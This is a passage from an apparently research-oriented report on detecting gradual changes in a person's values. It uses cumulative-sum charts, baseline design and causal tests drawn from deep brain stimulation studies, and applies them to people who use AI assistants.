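Monthly comparisons with a single baseline reading all share that reading's error, so they are not independent, and the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is closer to a third. But the false alarms tend to come in runs. If Nora felt unambitious on the day of the baseline reading, later readings would repeatedly make it look as if she had become more ambitious.

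The simplest correction is to make each test stricter. To keep the yearly risk of a false alarm at about 5% with twelve tests, each would need a threshold of about 2.87 standard errors, or 1.68 SD in Merner's data. A single comparison would then catch a 0.4 SD shift less than 2% of the time. A better method would use the order of the readings, since a real drift pushes one reading after another in the same direction and noise usually does not.

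### Adding up small deviations

Factories have long had this problem with machines that slip slightly out of adjustment. One of their solutions is the cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total of deviations from the baseline:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Here z is the latest reading's distance from the baseline average, divided by the standard deviation of that person's readings when nothing is changing. Subtracting the allowance k each time keeps ordinary noise from accumulating, and S never falls below zero. An S above the limit h triggers an alarm. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter on industrial quality control, advises setting k at half the shift one wants to detect quickly.

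Suppose Nora answers a few questions about achievement every week, and her priorities shift after week 4. The numbers in this example are invented, with k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Week | z | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 11 | 1.6 | 4.4 (alarm) |

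None of these readings is more than 1.7 standard deviations from the baseline, so testing each week separately would not have detected the change. S was last at zero in week 4, so the shift probably began soon afterwards. The seven readings since then average 1.13 standard deviations above the baseline, which is a rough estimate of the shift's size. To catch a fall in achievement as well, Nora would keep a second total using −z.

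According to tables published by the software company SAS, a one-directional chart with these settings gives a false alarm about once in 335 readings and detects a shift of one standard deviation after 8.4 readings on average. That standard deviation measures the noise in one person's readings, which is smaller than the spread between people. With a reliability of 0.828, a shift of 0.4 of the standard deviation between people is almost exactly one standard deviation of a person's own noise. So in about two months of weekly readings, a chart could catch a shift that a single comparison misses nine times out of ten.

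A cumulative-sum chart detects small, lasting shifts sooner than a chart that signals only when a single reading is three standard deviations from the mean. In the tables in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the single-reading chart takes 44 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a two-directional cumulative-sum chart with h = 5 takes about 10 and has fewer false alarms. The single-reading chart is slightly faster for a sudden jump of three standard deviations (2.0 readings against 2.6), and some factories run both.

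Psychologists have tried a similar chart on individual patients. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. Participants rated their restlessness on a phone five times a day for four months. The researchers took each person's first 28 days as a baseline, then tracked a running average in which the newest day counted for a tenth. The chart raised an alarm for 15 of the 22 people whose depressive symptoms returned, and in 10 of those cases the alarm came at least a month before the symptoms. It also raised an alarm for 5 of the 19 people who stayed well.

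Those five false alarms are about as many as expected. The researchers had tuned the chart to give one false alarm in 318 days. At that rate, about a quarter of healthy people would set it off within three months. The study shows that person-by-person charts can work on real psychological data. But people can fairly easily rate their restlessness five times a day, whereas nobody has shown that value priorities can be measured even weekly without the answers becoming automatic.

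### A baseline that is too short

These run lengths assume that the baseline average and the person's normal variability are known exactly. Nora had three baseline readings, so their average has a standard error of 0.58 times the standard deviation of her normal variability. About one time in five, the average would be too low by more than half a standard deviation. On the chart, that error would look like a permanent upward shift, and it would typically cause a false alarm within about 27 readings.

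Her normal variability is even less certain. Her three centred scores for achievement (−0.2, +0.2 and −0.3) have a standard deviation of 0.26, but with so few readings the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times that. If the estimate is too small, every z is too large and false alarms become more common. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends widening the limits to allow for this uncertainty, which slows detection only slightly when there are around 100 baseline readings. With three readings, the limits would have to be so wide that the chart would be nearly useless.

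Other health projects have used much longer baselines. In *Home-Based Connected Devices Combined With Statistical Process Control*, people with cystic fibrosis took home measurements for three months before the researchers set up a separate control chart for each indicator in each patient. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* warns that such charts also assume independent, normally distributed readings, although the running-average version tolerates departures from these assumptions fairly well.

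If someone starts using an AI assistant partway through a long baseline, drift becomes harder to detect because the average will be too close to the new values and the person's variability will look larger than it is.

### How an updated baseline hides slow drift

A monitor that compares each month only with the one before can miss a large change that happens gradually. If someone's priorities drift by 0.1 SD a month for two years, the total change is 2.4 SD. On a measure where the smallest reliable change is 1.15 SD, that total is large enough to detect, but each monthly change is far too small.

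| Month | Distance from the original baseline | Distance from the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 SD | 0.1 SD |
| 6 | 0.6 SD | 0.1 SD |
| 12 | 1.2 SD | 0.1 SD |
| 24 | 2.4 SD | 0.1 SD |

The true change from the original baseline passes the threshold at about twelve months and is twice as large a year later. The true change from one month to the next is always far below the threshold. Month-to-month comparisons have a 5.3% chance of raising an alarm in any one month, compared with 5% for someone who is not drifting, so the person would learn almost nothing from the few alarms that did occur.

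Public health agencies update the baselines they use to detect outbreaks because normal levels of disease rise and fall over the year. They often leave a gap between the baseline and the day being tested so that the start of an outbreak does not enter the baseline. One method tested in *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* compares each day with the previous seven, and another leaves out the most recent two days. *Syndromic Surveillance Using Veterinary Laboratory Data* describes a 50-day baseline with a 10-day gap, and a filter that removes suspected outbreaks from the baseline data.

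Such gaps suit outbreaks, which develop over days or weeks. A monitor for values would need a gap of at least a year, and even that would miss very slow drift. A drift of 0.02 SD a month adds up to only 0.24 SD in a year, but to 1.15 SD from a fixed baseline after nearly five years. The original record should therefore remain the main comparison, even if the person also compares each year with the last.

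### Changes that are neither noise nor drift

A score can change reliably for reasons that have nothing to do with values. People often do better on a task the second time because they have seen it before. *Effectiveness of a manual dexterity training program to improve executive functioning* included 25 preschool children who received no training. By the reliable change index, six of them improved on a test of attention and none got worse. Measurement error alone should have put fewer than one child over the upper threshold. The six may have learned the test or grown older. Behavioural tasks, such as choices between money now and money later, may have the same problem.

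People tend to report more distress the first time they answer a questionnaire than on later occasions, perhaps because the questions are new. In the study by Smit and Snippe, restlessness fell significantly below the baseline in 11 of the 19 people who stayed well. Some of them may have felt calmer, but some may only have got used to the question. Collecting a few practice responses and discarding them before the baseline begins would probably help.

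Asking people about their values may also change those values, at least briefly. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to reflect on their values changed the priorities they reported. In their own experiment, participants who did not chat with an AI system still drifted slightly towards personal aims over three rounds of writing advice on dilemmas and answering questions about their values. The dilemmas may have contributed to this drift as much as the questions did. Weekly monitoring over several years would involve far more questioning, and nobody knows what effect that would have. The best check would be to compare the user with people who answer the same questions on the same schedule without using the assistant.

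Measured values also vary slightly with the time of year. Bazaz, Hohm and Schaller (2026), in *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, analysed answers from 31,981 Americans over thirteen years. Achievement and power peaked in January and early February, with a smaller peak in July, while benevolence peaked in April and October. A group of users with a baseline in October and a follow-up in January might therefore seem to have become more ambitious and less caring just because of the season. The researchers warn that studies comparing people before and after an intervention can make this error. Different people answered in different months, so the cycles might partly reflect seasonal differences in who visits a survey website. The effects are also small for any one person and matter mainly for group averages. Repeating the questionnaire in the same month each year takes no extra work and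 removes most of the problem.

Life events are a bigger concern when the measurements come from one person. In *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026) reanalysed eight months of ratings from a man who relapsed into depression while reducing his medication. Across twelve negative states such as loneliness and worry, unpleasant events raised his ratings by 0.63 SD on average, about twice the 0.31 SD rise from the onset of depression, which the monitoring was meant to detect.

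Schreuder and colleagues tested two ways of adjusting for such events by comparing bad days with earlier bad days and weekends with earlier weekends. In simulations, true alarms came up to 16 readings earlier, but only when events had large effects and were recorded correctly. Randomly mislabelling some events made false alarms more frequent. The researchers also question whether anyone should trust an isolated alarm that soon disappears.

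Adjusting scores for life events is riskier for values than for mood. A bereavement might lower Nora's rating of achievement for a month because she is grieving, or permanently because she has decided that work matters less. Subtracting the effect of the bereavement would hide the permanent change, which is real value drift even though no machine caused it. She should record the event beside the score without adjusting the score.

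### How often an alarm would be right

If few people have changed, most of the alarms from even a fairly good monitor will be false. Suppose, for illustration, that the four patients in Merner's study whose ratings fell had really changed for the worse, and that the other 45 had not. A monitor as accurate as Smit and Snippe's chart would flag 68% of the people who had changed (its sensitivity) and pass 74% of those who had not (its specificity).

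| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really changed | 2.7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Not changed | 11.7 | 33.3 | 45 |
| Total | 14.4 | 34.6 | 49 |

Only 2.7 of the 14.4 alarms, or 19%, would be right. In Smit and Snippe's own study, 75% of alarms were right with the same accuracy, because more than half of the participants relapsed. The monitor is right more often about the people it does not flag. Of these, 96% have not changed, compared with 92% of the whole group.

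The monitoring program could require a second, separate alarm before taking a person's case further. If the errors in the two alarms were independent, this would double the share of correct alarms to about 38%, but the monitor would detect fewer than half of the people who had really changed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether an alarm leads to a conversation or to a change of treatment.

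### A schedule for one person

How often to measure depends on how quickly a change must be detected. The table uses the SAS figures for a one-directional chart with k = 0.5 and h = 4, a shift of 0.4 SD, a reliability of 0.828 and a well-measured baseline.

| Frequency of readings | Average delay before an alarm | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2 months | 6 years |
| Monthly | 8 months | 28 years |
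| Every six months | 4 years | 168 years |

The half-yearly follow-ups common in DBS research would be far too slow to catch a shift of this size in one patient. Weekly readings look much better, but the false-alarm figure applies to only one value watched in one direction. Watching ten values in both directions requires 20 running totals, which would produce a false alarm about every 17 weeks if they were roughly independent. Raising h from 4 to 6 would reduce this to about one false alarm every two and a half years but lengthen the average delay from 8 weeks to 12, which seems a good trade-off.

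A reliability of 0.828 may also be hard to reach with a short form. The 19-question forms that Rahman and colleagues used had reliabilities from 0.66 to 0.84, and those were for four broad groups of values. It would make sense for Nora to pick two or three values in advance and ask several questions about each, instead of one question about every value.

The following plan might work, though nobody has tested it. Nora would fill out a two-minute form every week, starting at least 17 weeks before she opens her account with the assistant. Twice a year, in the same two months each year, she would complete the full set of measures and her sister Ruth would rate her separately. After an alarm, Nora would repeat the full set within a couple of weeks before drawing any conclusion.

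Nora should also fix the alarm limits beforehand. In the cystic fibrosis project, clinical teams could change a patient's limits if alerts were too frequent and unjustified. That is reasonable when a doctor can examine the patient's lungs, but Nora has no independent check. If her priorities had drifted, even correct alarms would probably seem unjustified to her. If she changes a limit, she should keep the old one running alongside the new one.

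If Nora answers the same questions every week, she may start to answer from memory. Alternating between different forms would avoid this but could create a worse problem. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, scores on supposedly equivalent forms differed by up to 0.37 points on a six-point scale, about as much as the chatbots changed people's priorities. The researchers could correct for this because they rotated the forms across 200 people. Nora, on her own, couldn't tell whether her score changed because of the form or because her priorities had shifted.

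## Finding out whether the machine caused the change

A chart can show that someone's priorities have shifted and roughly when, but not why. Several things change in a patient's life within months of DBS surgery, and any of them could have caused the shift.

### What else could have changed the patient

| Possible cause | How it would probably show itself |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | The change follows switching on or a higher setting, and eases when the setting is lowered |
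| Electrode position | The change depends on which contact on the lead carries the current |
| Tissue damage from the operation | The change is there before anyone switches the device on |
| Less dopamine medication | The change follows a cut in the dose, often as apathy or low mood, and eases if the dose goes back up |
| Progress of the disease | The change comes slowly, whatever the settings, and also in patients without an implant |
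| Adjustment to sudden relief | The change follows better movement, and would follow any treatment that worked as well |
| Ordinary life events | The change follows a retirement, a bereavement or a move |

*Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and Silva, 2024) reviews 11 studies, some of which include evidence about whether stimulation caused a patient's symptoms. One patient became psychotic before anybody had activated the device, so stimulation cannot have been the cause. The reviewers mention tiny lesions from the implantation as a possible cause. Another patient's hypomania was largely under control 48 hours after doctors cut the frequency from 130 pulses per second to 5, which suggests that stimulation caused it. A woman who became manic a week after surgery recovered without any change to the electrode or the voltage, but her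 doctors had stopped her antidepressant and given her an antipsychotic, so her recovery is weak evidence about the cause.

Most patients are harder to classify because the causes overlap. A patient whose stimulator works well moves better, takes fewer pills and may go back to work, all in the same few months.

### How stimulation can make people hasty

The best-studied way in which DBS changes behaviour concerns how long people deliberate. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, review the evidence for a decision-threshold model, which works like this:

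1. While someone considers two options, noisy evidence for one or the other arrives from moment to moment.
2. The brain adds it up, so a running total moves towards one option or the other.
3. When the total reaches a threshold, the person acts.
4. If the options conflict, for example because they are almost equally good, the frontal cortex signals to the subthalamic nucleus, which raises the threshold. The person pauses and gathers more evidence.
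5. Stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus interferes with this adjustment. The threshold stays low and the person acts on less evidence.

In the simplest version, the total moves towards the preferred option at an average rate v, with random noise of a fixed size (here 1), and the person chooses when it reaches +a or −a. Then

chance of choosing the less preferred option = 1 / (1 + e^(2va))

average decision time = (a / v) × tanh(va)

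where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. With invented values for v and a:

| | v | a | Chooses the less preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy choice | 1 | 1 | 12% | 0.8 seconds |
| Hard choice, threshold raised | 0.5 | 2 | 12% | 3.0 seconds |
| Hard choice, threshold not raised | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 0.9 seconds |

A person who takes three seconds over the hard choice makes no more mistakes on it than on the easy one. A patient whose decision threshold fails to rise answers in under a second and makes more than twice as many mistakes.

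*Hold your horses* (Frank et al., 2007) compared patients' decisions with stimulation on and off. With stimulation on, patients sped up instead of slowing down when a decision involved conflict. Their dopamine medication did not affect this, but it did make them worse at learning from bad outcomes.

Later studies mostly support the model. Herz and colleagues describe three that used a task in which the position of a cue on a screen can prompt the wrong response. If stimulation weakens the pause, it should add errors mainly among the fastest responses. Two of the studies found this, and the third found a similar but non-significant effect. In *Hyperdirect projections from the supplementary motor area mediate subthalamic stimulation effects* (Meyer, Albares and colleagues, 2026), 19 patients had to press a button when they saw a diamond and hold back when they saw a cross. They wrongly pressed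 on 9.3% of crosses with stimulation on and 7.1% with it off. Thirteen made more errors on stimulation, five made fewer and one made the same number, so the average doesn't reliably predict how stimulation will affect any one patient.

Stimulation does not seem to distort every part of every decision. According to *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics*, the threshold should in many circumstances fall as a decision goes on. Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease*, report that stimulation does not affect this fall when there is no conflict, time pressure or reward.

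### Why haste is different from changed values

In the model, a person's preferences set the direction in which the total moves, and the threshold sets how far it has to go. Someone with a low threshold will more often act against their own priorities, even though those priorities haven't changed.

This suggests a test. Suppose a woman mildly prefers helping a friend to going to a concert (v = 0.5). After treatment she keeps choosing the concert. If she has only become hasty, making her wait should bring back her old choice. If her preference has reversed (v = −0.5), waiting should make the new choice more consistent. Using the same thresholds as before:

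| | Helps the friend when she answers at once | Helps the friend when made to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference, low threshold | 73% | 88% |
| Reversed preference | 27% | 12% |

Nobody has validated a compulsory delay as a test of values, and some people would use the wait to think of a more respectable answer. It would still be easy to add one to half of the dilemmas in a monitor's questionnaire.

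Experiments on other kinds of choice also suggest that ordinary stimulation changes the speed of decisions more than their content. According to *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, most studies find that it has no significant effect on choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. If a patient's discount rate rises after surgery, stimulation is therefore not the most likely reason. In one exception, Patel and colleagues aimed stimulation at decision-related activity in the subthalamic nucleus while patients played a gambling game, and the patients made fewer risky bets, much as in Voon's card-game experiment. Stimulation timed in this way can evidently affect what people choose, though a more cautious bet does not by itself show that a person's values have changed.

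### When stimulation and medication change together

Impulse control disorders mostly become less common after surgery, although they should become more common if stimulation makes people hasty. Herz and colleagues attribute the decline to lower doses of medication. Up to about a quarter of medicated Parkinson's patients have such a disorder, and dopamine drugs are the main suspected cause. Patients move better after surgery, so doctors can cut the dose.

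Amstutz, Petermann and colleagues (2025), in *Impulse Control Disorders and Effort‐Based Decision‐Making in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, tested ten patients in Bern before and about four months after surgery. In one task, patients could accept or refuse offers of on-screen apples, each worth about one US cent, for squeezing a handle with a given force.

| | Before surgery | Four months after |
|---|---|---|
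| Patients above the cut-off for an impulse control disorder | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average score for impulsive and compulsive behaviour | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Dopamine medication (levodopa equivalent) | 1,413 mg a day | 610 mg a day |
| Average decision time | 1.96 seconds | 1.67 seconds |
| Offers accepted | 82.2% | 82.2% |

On average, the patients decided faster but accepted exactly as many offers, as we would expect if their speed had changed but their willingness to work for money had not. But with only ten patients, the evidence is thin. The change in decision time was not statistically significant (P = 0.069). The impulsivity score did fall significantly (P = 0.033), but the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made, and they say the fall would not be significant if they had.

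They also combined these results with tests of 33 patients who had already had DBS for 40 months on average, and concluded that stimulation cut decision time by 0.33 seconds. But stimulation was not a significant predictor in their first model, which also included medication dose. It became significant after they removed the dose and two cognitive measures. Patients with stimulators took much less medication, so the two variables were closely correlated. Given the other experiments, stimulation probably did speed these patients up, but this study cannot separate its effect from that of the lower dose.

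To separate them, researchers would have to change one while holding the other constant. They can do this in several ways.

### Switching the stimulator on and off

In a blinded on/off comparison, the same patient takes the same tests with stimulation on and off, in random order, and neither the patient nor the examiner knows when it is on. Age, personality and family circumstances cannot explain a difference, since they are the same in both conditions.

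Parkinson's symptoms make this harder. With the device off, patients slow down, stiffen and may shake, so many can guess that it is off, and discomfort alone can alter how they answer. Herz and colleagues note that in some experiments stimulation made patients better at stopping a movement already under way, in others it made them worse, and in others it had no effect. In one study that found an improvement, stimulating a different target, part of the thalamus, worked as well, so the patients may have performed better simply because they felt better.

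One remedy is to switch stimulation on and off too quickly for symptoms to return. Herz, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation*, did this while patients judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Patients lost their normal tendency to slow down on difficult trials only when stimulation came 0.4 to 0.5 seconds after the dots appeared. This is strong evidence that stimulation affects this slowing. The method would not work for a change that takes months, because a burst lasting a fraction of a second can only reveal effects that appear just as fast.

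Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, point out a deeper problem. Suppose that a patient's personality changes under stimulation, and that expectation is not the reason. The current might have acted directly on the circuits involved, or it might have relieved the illness, with the relief changing the patient. Pugh and colleagues consider three possible results of an on/off trial:

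| | With stimulation on | With stimulation off | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No relief, but personality changes | No change | Stimulation acts directly |
| B | Relief, but no personality change | No change | Relief does not have to change personality |
| C | Relief and personality changes | No change | Either explanation is possible |

Most reported cases look like C. For instance, the couples in the early French studies struggled after successful operations. An on/off trial could show that such a change depends on the device, but not how.

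### Changing the contact or the dose

Clinicians can move the current to another contact or change its strength instead of switching the device off. Pugh and colleagues suggest using these adjustments to test whether stimulating the intended target causes the personality change. If it causes both the personality change and the relief of symptoms, the two should increase and decrease together as the settings vary. If the personality change comes from current leaking into neighbouring tissue, some settings should alter one without the other. Newer leads that steer current in one direction make such tests easier.

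*Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* (Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a video-recorded case of a 73-year-old man with leads on both sides of the brain and no psychiatric history. At one clinic visit he was calm and said little, but fifteen minutes after the settings on both sides were changed, he was talkative and agitated. He jumped up, shouted "I was going to trick you!", kicked during a walking test and could not stop laughing. He denied feeling euphoric and had no insight into his impulsiveness. Later, at a restaurant, he grabbed a waitress.

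Two weeks after that visit, the team retested the suspect settings one at a time, six hours after the patient's morning medication to limit its influence. He rated his mood on a scale where higher scores are worse, and his excitement from 0 to 10.

| Step | Mood score | Excitement |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 51 | 2–3 |
| More current through the lower contact on the right | 43 | 3–4 |
| Lower contact on the left added | −4 | 5 |
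| Current on the right reduced again | −3 | 4 |
| Usual settings restored | 46 | 3 |

He became ecstatic as soon as the left contact came on, paced the room and grabbed an examiner by the leg. He calmed down when the usual settings returned. The team had previously blamed the right side, and changing one thing at a time corrected that mistake. His excitement rating moved by only two or three points while his behaviour changed completely, so it is risky to rely on a single self-rating.

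The evidence that stimulation caused these episodes is about as good as evidence from one person can be. They started soon after a change of settings, ended when it was reversed, and returned when the team repeated it. But Coutinho and colleagues describe no blinding, and they could not test stimulation on the left side alone because the patient was in distress. The episodes were also changes of mood. The man said he both wanted and did not want to behave as he did, so his values may well have been intact throughout.

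Another option is to change the frequency. *20 Hz beta stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus improves response inhibition* (Kricheldorff, Sauer and Witt, 2025) reports a double-blind crossover, in which each of 17 patients tried different settings without anyone present knowing which was active. In this study, stimulation at 20 pulses per second improved patients' ability to hold back a response.

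Changing the contact or dose works best as a test when the effect appears within minutes. If a value takes a year to shift, the clinician would have to leave a possibly worse setting in place for about as long, while the disease progressed and the patient's circumstances changed.

### Delaying activation

In a delayed-start trial, every patient receives the implant, but the researchers switch it on at once for a randomly chosen half and some months later for the rest. Until then, both groups have had the operation and hope to improve. Life events such as bereavement and retirement should be about equally common in each. If only the stimulated group changes, neither surgery nor expectation can explain it. If both groups change equally, Pugh and colleagues would suspect expectation. They know of one result of this kind and advise caution about it.

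This design handles lasting effects better than an on/off comparison because it doesn't require the effects of stimulation to wear off. It still cannot separate the effects of stimulation from those of symptom relief or the lower medication dose that usually comes with it. The comparison also ends when the second group's devices are turned on. A three-month delay would be too short to detect a shift that takes two years, and leaving people's working implants off for two years would be hard to justify.

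### Comparing patients with people who have no implant

Researchers can follow a control group of patients without DBS for years. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* compared 23 patients with DBS, 23 treated only with drugs and 23 healthy people. Both patient groups were less agreeable and less conscientious than the healthy people, which suggests that the disease or its drugs affect these traits with or without an implant. The two patient groups differed only in extraversion (23.0 on average with DBS, 27.6 without), and this difference is harder to interpret.

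The DBS patients had also been ill for about twice as long, 17 years compared with 8.7, and were more depressed. Either could make someone less outgoing. Nobody had tested them before surgery, so they may have been less extraverted all along. The paper concludes that DBS had no significant impact on personality, but the study cannot show this either, for the same reasons. A useful control group would have to match the DBS patients in age, length of illness, medication and mood, and researchers would have to test both groups before treatment. Even then, people who choose brain surgery may differ from those who refuse it in ways nobody has measured.

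Pugh and colleagues argue that even a randomised control group would often fail to show what caused the change. To separate the effects of stimulation from those of symptom relief, the controls would need to start in the same condition as the DBS patients and improve as much by some other means. Few such people exist, because doctors mostly use DBS when other treatments have failed. Surgeons can destroy a small piece of brain tissue instead of stimulating it, but Pugh and colleagues think DBS is the better treatment for most candidates. It would be unethical to give patients a worse treatment just to find out why personalities change.

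### Repeated periods in one person

In a single-person trial, a patient's stimulator might alternate between two acceptable settings, with a coin toss deciding which comes first in each pair of weeks. If the choice of setting makes no difference, the chance that a particular setting will produce the higher score in each of five pairs is 1 in 32. This is the only design here that directly tests whether the machine affects this particular patient. The Oxford evidence scale that Pugh and colleagues reproduce puts such trials in the top class of evidence about common harms.

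It depends on the effect appearing and fading within each period. Suppose an effect builds up and fades with a half-life of eight weeks, meaning that it covers half of the remaining distance every eight weeks. If a coin toss decides whether the machine is on in each period, the average difference between the ends of on and off periods is a fraction of the full effect, 1 − 2^(−length/8), with the length in weeks:

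| Length of each period | Share of the full effect that shows |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 1 week | 8% |
| 4 weeks | 29% |
| 8 weeks | 50% |
| 26 weeks | 89% |

The half-life is invented, but the problem is general. Half-year periods would capture most of this effect, but five pairs would take five years. A permanent change would be a bigger problem, because after the first on period it would be present in every later period, whether on or off.

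### Does it matter what caused the change?

Pugh and colleagues doubt that it matters much whether stimulation changes people directly or by relieving their illness. A personality change may matter to the patient either way, and few patients have an equally good alternative treatment. They acknowledge that the cause would become important if such an alternative existed.

They are right about how patients experience these changes, but knowing the cause also helps a monitor decide what to do. If a ventral contact is making a man euphoric, a clinician can move the current. If he is restless because he can walk again, changing the settings might only take away his ability to walk. Their exception also applies to most AI users. Someone who suspects that an assistant caused a change can use it less, turn off its memory or try another one, and usually gives up far less than a Parkinson's patient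 would by switching off a stimulator.

Pugh and colleagues also note that drugs wear off between doses, so patients regularly find out what they are like without them. A DBS stimulator usually runs continuously, so its user judges the treatment while under its influence. An AI assistant could be like either, depending on whether its user ever stops using it for long enough to notice a difference.

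### Testing an AI assistant

The designs carry over to AI use fairly directly, though these versions are proposals that nobody has validated.

| Test | Closest equivalent in DBS | What it can help separate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned break | Switching off | All effects of current use from other causes | The user knows, and loses the help as well |
| Randomised days | Repeated periods in one person | Fast effects on mood or choice | Slow effects carry over from day to day |
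| Non-adaptive version | Constant instead of adaptive stimulation | Adaptation to this user from AI conversation in general | The fixed version may also be less useful |
| Memory reset | Changing the settings | The influence of stored records | The assistant soon learns the same things again |

Suppose that a year after Nora, the invented teacher, opened her account, her chart shows a lasting rise in achievement. The assistant may have caused it, but so may other events, such as the arrival of a new head who rewards ambition or her daughter leaving home. She should list such events before she starts any test, while she does not yet know which explanation the result will support.

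A four-week break from the assistant would have the same flaw as switching off a stimulator. Her lesson planning would take longer without help, and she might value achievement less because she was tired. She could reduce this problem by taking the break during the school holidays, provided she compared it with a holiday in which she used the assistant.

Randomising days would suit a narrower question, such as whether she makes more ambitious plans on days when she has discussed them with the assistant, but it would be nearly useless for detecting changes in her values. With a half-life of eight weeks, it would show about 1% of the effect. If the full effect were 0.4 SD, that would be about 0.005 SD, which is far too small to detect in one person.

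Nora could switch to a version of the assistant that keeps no memory and does not adapt, and still get most of the help. If her score drifted back over several months on that version, adaptation would be a more likely cause of the change than AI conversation in general. The test might be blinded if the provider or a friend controlled the setting, though Nora would probably notice when the assistant forgot her sister's name. The provider could also remove only the records about her goals.

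A memory reset is quicker but easier to misread. Suppose the assistant has stored a note that Nora wants to become a head teacher, and keeps bringing it up. After a reset, the reminders should stop, and any effect that depends on them should fade. But if she now wants the promotion, she will soon mention it again, because the reset cleared the assistant's memory and not hers.

Companies also replace or retune their models, sometimes without telling users much. In a single-person trial, this is like a clinician reprogramming a stimulator between visits. Nora should record the model's version with each reading and start a new comparison if the version changes.

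### When the change survives a break

If Nora takes her break and her achievement score stays high, the assistant may still have raised it, because an effect can outlast its cause. In one case that Lellis and colleagues review, a man's mania with psychosis persisted for six weeks after doctors stopped stimulation, and he needed hospital treatment. The reviewers link this to possible lasting changes in the circuits that stimulation had affected.

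A changed value could last much longer. The assistant may have given Nora an argument she still accepts. She may also have applied for a promotion, joined a committee and started seeing more of her ambitious colleagues, all of which would continue to encourage her when she wasn't using the assistant. Similarly, a student whose teacher persuaded her to care about justice may still care after the course ends, but this doesn't show that the teacher had no influence.

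A change that persists through a break from the assistant reveals little about what caused it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was an even chance before the break that the assistant caused Nora's shift, and that 80% of shifts caused by an assistant would survive a four-week break, compared with 95% of shifts with other causes. If Nora's score stays high, the chance that the assistant was responsible falls only from 50% to 46%. If her score drops back, that chance rises to 80%. A reversal is therefore much more informative than persistence, although tiredness or a change of mood during the break could also produce one.

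For lasting effects, a delayed start is the better design because it compares people with different amounts of exposure and does not require anything to fade. A company could give a new memory feature to a random half of the users who want it and make the others wait a year. If 30% of the first group and 20% of the second had shifted reliably towards achievement by the end of that year, the feature would be the likely reason for the extra 10 percentage points. Assuming the feature had not also prevented anyone from shifting, about a third of the users who shifted in the first group would not have done so without it, but the trial could not identify which ones. If Nora had been in the first group and shifted, the chance that the feature was responsible would be about one in three, unless her own records suggested otherwise.

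## Monitoring people who work closely with AI systems

Nobody seems to have published a trial that followed AI users' values for a year or more. Researchers have either measured values around a single conversation or followed users for weeks or months while measuring something else. A monitor for AI users has to draw on both kinds of study, and on what is known about how assistants build models of their users over time.

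### What one conversation can do

The most direct evidence comes from a September 2026 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which is the source of the 0.4 SD shift used in the earlier calculations. In it, 200 American adults read three real dilemmas that strangers had posted online, wrote advice on each, and filled in a different short form of the PVQ-RR each time. In every dilemma, personal interests conflicted with obligations to others. One came from a 23-year-old man who paid half his family's rent and did most of the caring for a younger sibling, but had signed a lease two hours away.

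Before giving advice on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed text in which AI models had restated the main considerations. The chatbots had instructions to act as a thinking partner and never to recommend anything, and the instructions named no values. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main outcome was personal focus, the weight a person gives to openness to change and self-enhancement minus the weight they give to conservation and self-transcendence. On a six-point scale, it rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) more among people who chatted than among people who read, and all three chatbots had similar effects. Most of the rise came from self-enhancement (achievement and power), while ratings of concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, which took about six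 minutes, the groups differed by less than 0.1 points.

The shift had therefore largely disappeared by the next task, but perhaps not completely. About a third of the gap closed because the readers kept drifting towards personal aims, not because the chatters moved back. With 50 people per group, the experiment could also easily have missed a remaining difference of 0.2 points. The chatters also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, so some of the effect may have come from extra thinking rather than from the AI.

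Participants' opinions of the chatbot did not predict how much they shifted. Seven ratings, including trust, likeability and reply quality, together explained a statistically non-significant 7.5% of the variation in the shift. One short form per occasion is a noisy measure of one person's shift, so the study could have missed a modest link. Still, asking users whether they trust their assistant looks like a poor way to find out whether it has influenced them.

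These results don't show what months of use would do. The effect might fade after every conversation, weaken as people get used to the assistant, or build up. Suppose that each conversation shifts someone by 0.4 SD and that 1% of the shift stays. An experiment of this size couldn't detect that residue, but if the residues simply added up, a year of daily conversations would move the person by about 1.5 SD. The participants were also advising strangers, and people may respond differently when the dilemma is their own. Even a temporary shift can distort a monitor's measurements, so Nora, for example, should fill in her weekly form before she opens the assistant that day.

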